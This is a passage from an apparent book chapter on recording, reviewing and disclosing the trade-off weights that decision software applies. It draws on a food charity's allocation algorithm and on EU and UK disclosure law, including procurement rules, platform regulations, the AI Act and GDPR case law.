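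Lee and colleagues combined the models by having each one rank every possible recipient and adding up the rankings with the Borda count, the voting rule from the chapter on language models. All but one of the participants thought that votes should depend on a person's role. On average they gave staff 46 per cent of the voting weight, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. With three staff and eight recipient organisations, each employee's view counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's.

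The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff's decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of recipients | 5% | 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had feared that a more equal distribution would mean longer drives, but on these records it could have distributed food more equally without them. The existing pattern came more from habit and memory than from deliberate choice. The test can't show whether every recipient would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have signed up for the trips.

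The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity didn't have their contact details and that most of them knew nothing about how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. Those are practical reasons, but the staff have interests of their own, such as getting deliveries at convenient times.

Economists use the term "externalities" for a decision's effects on people who were not part of it. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) propose identifying who bears these effects and adding them to the objective function, with one weight for harms and another for benefits. In their example, a company assigns time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting times and loses the conversations that people used to have there. Their method helps to identify people the original objective left out. But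 somebody still has to set the two new weights, and those affected may again have no say in them.

There is no agreed standard for involving people in these choices. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed projects that involve people in designing AI and found that they lacked a shared set of principles. An organisation that reports having "consulted stakeholders" should therefore say whom it asked, who dropped out and how much each group's answers counted.

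### When agreement depends on vagueness

The food charity's participants all wanted to help poorer areas and keep journeys reasonable, and many were reassured to see this in one another's models. But staff gave much more weight to travel time and to how long ago a recipient had last received food, while the other groups spread their weights more evenly. One volunteer was dismayed by how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less.

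Departments can work together for years on the understanding that "price and service both matter", and some managers would rather not ask for an exact figure because it might start an argument that nobody wins. This objection is serious where people decide each case themselves, because they can give way on one order and insist on the next. It is weaker once software makes the recommendations, because the software applies some exchange rate between price and service to every order, and the department that loses by it may not find out.

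Openness can also correct people's assumptions about where they disagree. Staff at the charity had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. When they saw that some of the volunteers' models gave need as much weight as distance, one employee began to wonder whether she had only been hearing from the people who complained. The staff also found that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations.

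If a group can't agree, the software can leave the disputed part for people to decide. The charity's system shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher chooses. A buyer whose managers can't decide between €90 and €140 a week could ask the software to list the winner at each value.

### What to write down

An organisation needs to record how much of one goal it has agreed to give up for another, so that people can still find the decision years later. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people in the United States who build optimisation models for logistics, healthcare, manufacturing and other fields. Clients typically began with vague or contradictory goals, and the developers worked out the details over many meetings. One transport developer said that "99% of the time, something was not included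 in the model" from the customer's point of view. Others showed clients a proposed solution because people could criticise a schedule or a route more easily than a formula.

Lawless and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed often recorded assumptions and trade-offs only in ad hoc notes or a single presentation, so these were easily lost as projects changed. The researchers suggest using a structured document like the "model cards" that some developers publish with machine learning models. Six of the 15 interviewees were doctoral students and none were managers, so the study may have missed records that companies keep elsewhere.

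The table shows what such a record could contain for the machine-part buyer. All the entries are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal in words | Get working parts before the old ones fail, without overpaying |
| Proxy and its known gaps | The promised delivery time, which doesn't show how often a supplier is late |
| Constraint | A valid safety certificate |
| Exchange rate | €120 for each week saved, based on the cost of hiring a machine; managers' estimates ran from €105 to €140 |
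| Threshold and implied cost of errors | A manager checks any order with more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving late, so one missed late order counts as much as nine needless checks |
| Rejected alternatives | Weights of 40 and 60 per cent with a relative price formula, because the value of a week would have depended on the lowest bid |
| People asked | Production, finance and purchasing, but not the suppliers' workers |
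| Owner | The head of purchasing |
| Next review | In twelve months, or earlier if one of the listed events occurs |

It helps to write down the goal before looking at the available data. At CarCorp, the firm that sold car-loan leads, "quality" came to mean a credit score above 500 because of what happened to be in the database. If the goal had been written down, staff could have compared that number with it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that firms often consider too few criteria when evaluating strategic options, and that considering more leads to better decisions.

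Recording the rejected alternatives shows later readers which choices were deliberate. Without that record, a new manager who finds a threshold of 10 per cent can't tell whether somebody compared it with 5 and 20 per cent or just accepted the software's default.

Even an honest record is limited, because people can write down only the choices they noticed making. The designers of the Three Mile Island simulator probably never noticed that they had left out combinations of independent faults. A correctly recorded priority can also have unexpected effects. For example, software that gives €120 for each promised week may start to favour suppliers who promise dates they can't keep. So an organisation also has to test what the system does, with methods like those in the previous chapter.

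### When to look again

Some of the developers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed handed a working prototype to another team to deploy, and responsibility for monitoring and updates sometimes passed to the client. A named owner matters most at this handover, because a system can run for years after everyone who understood its weights has left.

An update to the underlying model should trigger a review even if the organisation has changed nothing else. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini, the AI shopping assistant in the earlier experiment began to choose a different lamp. The owner can prepare for this by keeping a few test cases close to the agreed exchange rate. If the agreed rate is €120 per week saved, the system should pay €110 to save a week and refuse to pay €130. If it accepts both offers after an update, it is placing a higher value on a week than agreed, and the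 owner can correct this before the system places any orders.

A change in the offers can matter just as much. Swing weights that a buyer set for delivery times of 13 to 18 weeks become misleading when a new supplier offers 4 weeks. A rate in euros per week stays valid for longer, but the buyer may not value the fourth week as much as the fourteenth. Priorities among overall outcomes may stay valid for longer still. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that an organisation can keep the same weights on outcomes and calculate a new allocation policy when patients, donors or medical practice change.

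The reasons behind a number can also stop being true. The buyer's €120 came from the cost of hiring a machine, so the company should review it if hire prices double or it buys a spare. The owner of a threshold should watch the number of cases and staff, since a busy week can shift the threshold, as it did for the invoice team. Frequent overrides are another warning. If buyers keep rejecting the top-ranked supplier, they may know something the formula leaves out or disagree with the rate. A fixed yearly review is still useful for catching changes too slow to set off any of these triggers.

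### Who gets to see the numbers

Organisations often have a reason to keep such a record private, because the people they rank could use it to improve their position. Telgen and Schotanus argue that in a tender the buyer should want this, because suppliers who know the whole formula can make better bids.

Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no data on whether bids improve in practice. The argument also depends on competition. The supplier in the earlier example can save a week for €80 and knows that the buyer would pay €120. If it has several rivals, it can't charge much more than €80, but without rivals it can ask for almost €120. A buyer with only one possible supplier therefore has a good reason to keep private what it would pay.

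The argument also assumes that the score measures what the buyer wants. If the formula rewards promised delivery times, publishing it will lead suppliers to promise earlier delivery without necessarily delivering earlier. The buyer would do better to fix the measure than to hide the formula, for example by deducting €120 from the payment for each week of delay. Secrecy offers little protection against a supplier that bids every year, because it can work out roughly what wins.

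Disclosure is riskier when a system is used to find people who are trying to avoid detection. A fraudster who knew which features of an invoice raise its score could change them. But an organisation can publish its priorities without publishing its detection methods. A company can tell its suppliers that it treats a missed faulty invoice as nine times as bad as a needless delay without helping anyone disguise an invoice. The American tax authority could have said whether it was using its model to find the most unpaid tax or the most wrongly claimed credits, without revealing how the model scored returns.

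## What does the law require organisations to disclose?

A company can usually decide whether to tell suppliers how it weighs price against delivery time. But European law requires disclosure from public buyers, online platforms, makers of certain AI systems and companies that let software make important decisions about individuals. Some laws require an organisation to disclose its objective, others its weights or the reasons for them. The people affected receive only some of this information early enough to act on it.

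| Law | What the organisation must disclose | To whom | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU procurement directive, Article 67 | Criteria and their weights | Bidders | Before they bid | In force; the Commission wants to replace it |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | Criteria, their importance and the method of assessment | Bidders | Before they bid | In force |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Main ranking parameters and their importance, or the reasons for it | Sellers; for search engines, everyone | At all times | The Commission wants to repeal it |
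| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main parameters and the reasons for their importance | Users | At all times | In force |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Objective, parameters and reasons for key design choices | Authorities | Before the system goes on sale | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 | How software used a person's data to reach a decision | That person | On request | In force; the Commission wants to amend it |

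### Public tenders in the EU

Article 67 of the 2014 procurement directive, *Contract award criteria*, requires a public buyer that doesn't choose on price alone to state the relative weight of each criterion in the tender documents. The buyer may give a range instead of a single figure. If it has objective reasons for not setting weights, it can list the criteria in decreasing order of importance. It doesn't have to explain why it prefers one criterion to another.

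Both alternatives leave the buyer wide discretion over the weights. If a buyer announces a weight of 30 to 50 per cent for price, with the rest for delivery, it can more than halve the value it puts on a week of delivery time, relative to price, by choosing 50 per cent instead of 30. If it announces only that price matters more than delivery, the weight on price could be 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

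The directive doesn't require buyers to publish their scoring formulas. The leading case is *TNS Dimarso* (2016), which the EU's Court of Justice decided under an earlier directive with very similar wording. In 2012 the Flemish Region invited bids for a housing survey worth about €1.4 million and announced that quality and price would each count for 50 of 100 points. Its evaluation committee then graded quality as high, satisfactory or low, a scale the tender documents hadn't mentioned. It used no scale for price.

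| Bidder | Quality | Price of the basic survey | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos Belgium | High | €913,570 | 1 |
| Significant GfK | High | €975,520 | 2 |
| TNS Dimarso | High | €987,360 | 3 |
| New Information & Data | Low | €842,608 | 4 |

Dimarso challenged the result. The Court of Justice held that a buyer need not publish the method it uses to evaluate and rank bids. To avoid favouritism, the buyer must choose the method before opening the bids, unless it can show why this was impossible. The method may not alter the published criteria or weights. The Court doubted that the Flemish ranking had respected the equal weights, but it left that question to the Belgian court.

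The figures show why it had doubts. The three bids graded high counted as equal in quality, whatever their differences, so they were ranked by price alone. Bids with different grades were ranked by quality. Dimarso's high-graded bid finished ahead of a low-graded bid that was €144,752 cheaper, so the ranking treated a high grade as worth at least that much more than a low one.

The Court wanted bidders to know "the actual importance given to an award criterion relative to another", but bidders can't work this out from the weights alone. In the earlier tender for a machine part, four formulas all fitted the published weights of 40 and 60 per cent, yet a week was worth anything from €56 to €500 depending on the formula. A ban on altering the weights works against crude cases such as the three-grade scale, but a judge would struggle to say which of those four formulas altered the weights.

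Lehtonen and Virtanen note that nobody fully knows which formulas European buyers use, because the directive doesn't require buyers to publish them. They cite research from Finland, where relative formulas are widespread and are the default in electronic tendering systems. A Finnish buyer could therefore let the lowest bid influence the value of a week without choosing to.

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Public Procurement Act. Quality would normally count for at least 30 per cent, or 50 per cent in labour-intensive contracts, according to the Commission's announcement in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026). Buyers could give quality less weight if they explained how else they would ensure it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to negotiate the text. Loyens & Loeff's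 *From three Directives to one Regulation* explains that the new rules would not apply until two years after entering into force.

When legislators set a minimum weight, they set a priority in public, but its effect would still depend on the price formula. In the earlier tender where the better bid cost 4 per cent more, that bid would win under one price formula and lose under another if quality had a 30 per cent weight.

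### The British alternative

The United Kingdom now requires more disclosure than the EU directive. Under its Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, buyers must publish an "assessment methodology", which the UK government's *Module 7 assessment and award of contracts* defines as a description of how they will assess tenders against the criteria. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway, buyers must include it in the tender notice, along with the criteria and their relative importance.

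A supplier bidding in Cardiff should therefore be able to find out how the buyer will turn a price into points, but a supplier bidding in Ghent may learn only the percentage weight given to price. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance assessing competitive tenders* also warns that the choice of methodology can directly affect value for money, and tells buyers to test different methodologies and weights on possible scenarios.

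The Act doesn't guarantee that a bidder can calculate the value of a week. If the buyer publishes a relative formula, the points still depend on rivals' prices. The buyer can also rank the criteria by importance instead of giving percentages. Like buyers in the EU, the buyer doesn't have to justify its priorities.

### What platforms must explain

Article 5 of the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation protects companies that sell through marketplaces, app stores and booking sites. These platforms must describe in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine ranking, and give the reasons for their relative importance. If sellers can pay for a better position, the platform must explain how. Search engines must publish a description of their main parameters and the relative importance of each, but neither platforms nor search engines have to reveal their algorithms.

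Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users similar information. A platform that recommends posts, products or videos must state in its terms the most significant criteria for its recommendations and the reasons for their relative importance. It must also describe any options users have to change those criteria. Small platforms are exempt.

Neither article requires organisations to disclose numerical weights. A marketplace would arguably comply by writing that it ranks products by relevance and price, and that relevance counts more because shoppers want to find what they searched for. But this wouldn't tell a seller how much a price cut would help. In the earlier example of two pairs of headphones, the cheaper pair came first only if a euro of price counted for more than half as much as a euro of the product's estimated value to the user. If "relevance" means that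 estimated value, the marketplace's statement would be true whether a euro of price counted for 40 or 60 per cent as much, but the more expensive pair would come first at 40 per cent and the cheaper pair at 60. X's list of what each click and reply is worth goes well beyond what Article 27 requires.

The duty to sellers may disappear, because the Commission proposed repealing the platform-to-business regulation in November 2025. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the repeal as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications to EU digital law. By June 2026 two parliamentary committees had a draft report on the package, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The regulation remains law until Parliament and the Council adopt the repeal.

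If the P2B Regulation were repealed, sellers on marketplaces would lose less than companies that depend on search engines, because Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms but not search engines, which the act treats as a separate category. The Digital Markets Act takes its definitions of services such as search engines from the P2B Regulation. Göhsl (2026) therefore argues in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that legislators would have to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act before repealing the regulation.

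The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission designates. It regulates how they rank products and services as well as what they must disclose. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and it must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. Article 13 bars gatekeepers from evading their duties, for example through page design.

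This avoids one difficulty with disclosure, which is that an outsider often can't tell from a list what the platform was aiming at. A regulator enforcing Article 6(5) has to show that the gatekeeper favoured itself, but not why. The rule still doesn't restrict most priorities. Franck and Peitz conclude that the act constrains the design of recommendations without regulating the power to recommend as such. For example, a gatekeeper might satisfy the ban on self-preferencing if it ranked every seller, including itself, by how long each product page kept people on the site, though few shoppers would choose that priority.

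### The objective of a high-risk system

The AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of record described in the previous chapter. A provider must prepare technical documentation before selling a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires this documentation to include "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of the different parameters, and the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions. The provider of a system like the American hospital software would have to record that the software predicted next year's medical costs, and explain why it was designed to do so.

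The annex also covers trade-offs, but only in the technical solutions a provider adopts to meet the act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. A provider might therefore have to record that it gave up some accuracy to make a system easier to supervise. It might also have to record how much weight the system gives to speed relative to cost, depending on how authorities interpret "key design choices".

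The documentation is for the authorities. A company that buys the system gets instructions for use, and a job applicant ranked by the system gets neither. Outsiders would usually learn that an objective was badly chosen only if an authority asked for the documentation and acted on it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a few days beforehand the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed the timetable. The duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the delay covers systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The regulation also simplifies the documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for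 somewhat larger "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### A refused phone contract

Individuals have a separate right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had judged by automated means that CK's finances weren't good enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the decision. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

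According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm sent CK a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, although the phone company had refused the contract for poor credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the firm had done enough, even though the firm had provided nothing more.

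An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check this information.

The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The person must be able to understand which personal data the software used and how. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The operator must explain the system however complex it is. The firm must also explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it sent to CK.

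The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In an invented example, the firm might tell CK that two more years at the same address would have led to a contract. Like an auditor's test that changes one input at a time, this explanation reveals part of the weighting. But it wouldn't explain why the operator wanted so much certainty before agreeing to a contract worth €10 a month. The operator may have decided that one unpaid bill was as bad as losing twenty good customers, and the judgment doesn't clearly entitle CK to know that.

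If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the Court ruled that it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The company may still be allowed to keep its formula from the customer. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

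The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A credit agency may be covered even if its client takes the final step. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that a score itself counts as the automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR too, but MLex reports that the June draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions.

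### Whether the disclosures are true

Court cases provide some evidence on compliance, but they show only that a particular disclosure failed, not how often disclosures fail. The Austrian case shows why stated weights shouldn't be accepted without checking, because the "equal weighting" accompanied a score that didn't match the actual decision. The Flemish Region also published equal weights, but its committee then used a method that probably didn't apply them. Both problems were discovered because someone who had lost a contract sued.

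Checking a platform's statement is harder. Counting how many platforms have published their main parameters would measure formal compliance, but a statement like "relevance matters most" fits so many sets of weights that it can hardly be false. X disclosed much more, yet an outside reader still couldn't tell whether one rule was switched on. In September 2026, after both transparency articles had been in force for years, Franck and Peitz wrote that users and sellers often can't observe whether a prominent position reflects relevance, payment or the platform's own interests. Compliance with the disclosure rules for high-risk AI systems has not yet been tested.

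### Suppliers and customers outside these rules

None of these laws would normally require a private manufacturer to know that its software values a week at €2,500, or to tell its suppliers. Article 67 binds public buyers, and the platform rules don't apply because the manufacturer isn't running a marketplace. Choosing suppliers isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The GDPR protects people, so a supplier that is a company can't use it to ask for an explanation.

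Customers who are individuals have somewhat more protection. They can ask a shop for the personal data it holds about them, which can include a score the shop has calculated. But being low on a sales call list probably doesn't affect them significantly enough to give them a right to an explanation. Somebody in Europe whose loan request never reached a dealer because of a credit score of 490 would have a stronger case. A system that assessed people's credit would also fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

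The rules for language models give little help to a buyer who asks one to recommend a supplier. Annex XI of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires makers of general-purpose models to document what a model "is designed to optimise for". This documentation goes to authorities and covers how the maker designed and trained the model. It is unlikely to mention that the model's recommendations trade a 35 per cent higher price for an extra tenth of a star, since researchers found that rate by experiment and perhaps nobody chose it.

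There is a reasonable case for exempting private purchasing from disclosure rules. A manufacturer that overvalues speed mostly wastes its own money, and a rejected supplier can look for other customers. Publishing how much the manufacturer would give up for speed could also weaken its position with a supplier that has no rivals. These arguments apply less well to software that flags invoices, because the company saves money by catching errors while honest suppliers whose invoices are flagged wait to be paid. In both cases, the company still has reason to know what priorities its software applies. It can make disclosure a condition of buying the software, and ask the vendor for the same information that Annex IV requires for high-risk systems.
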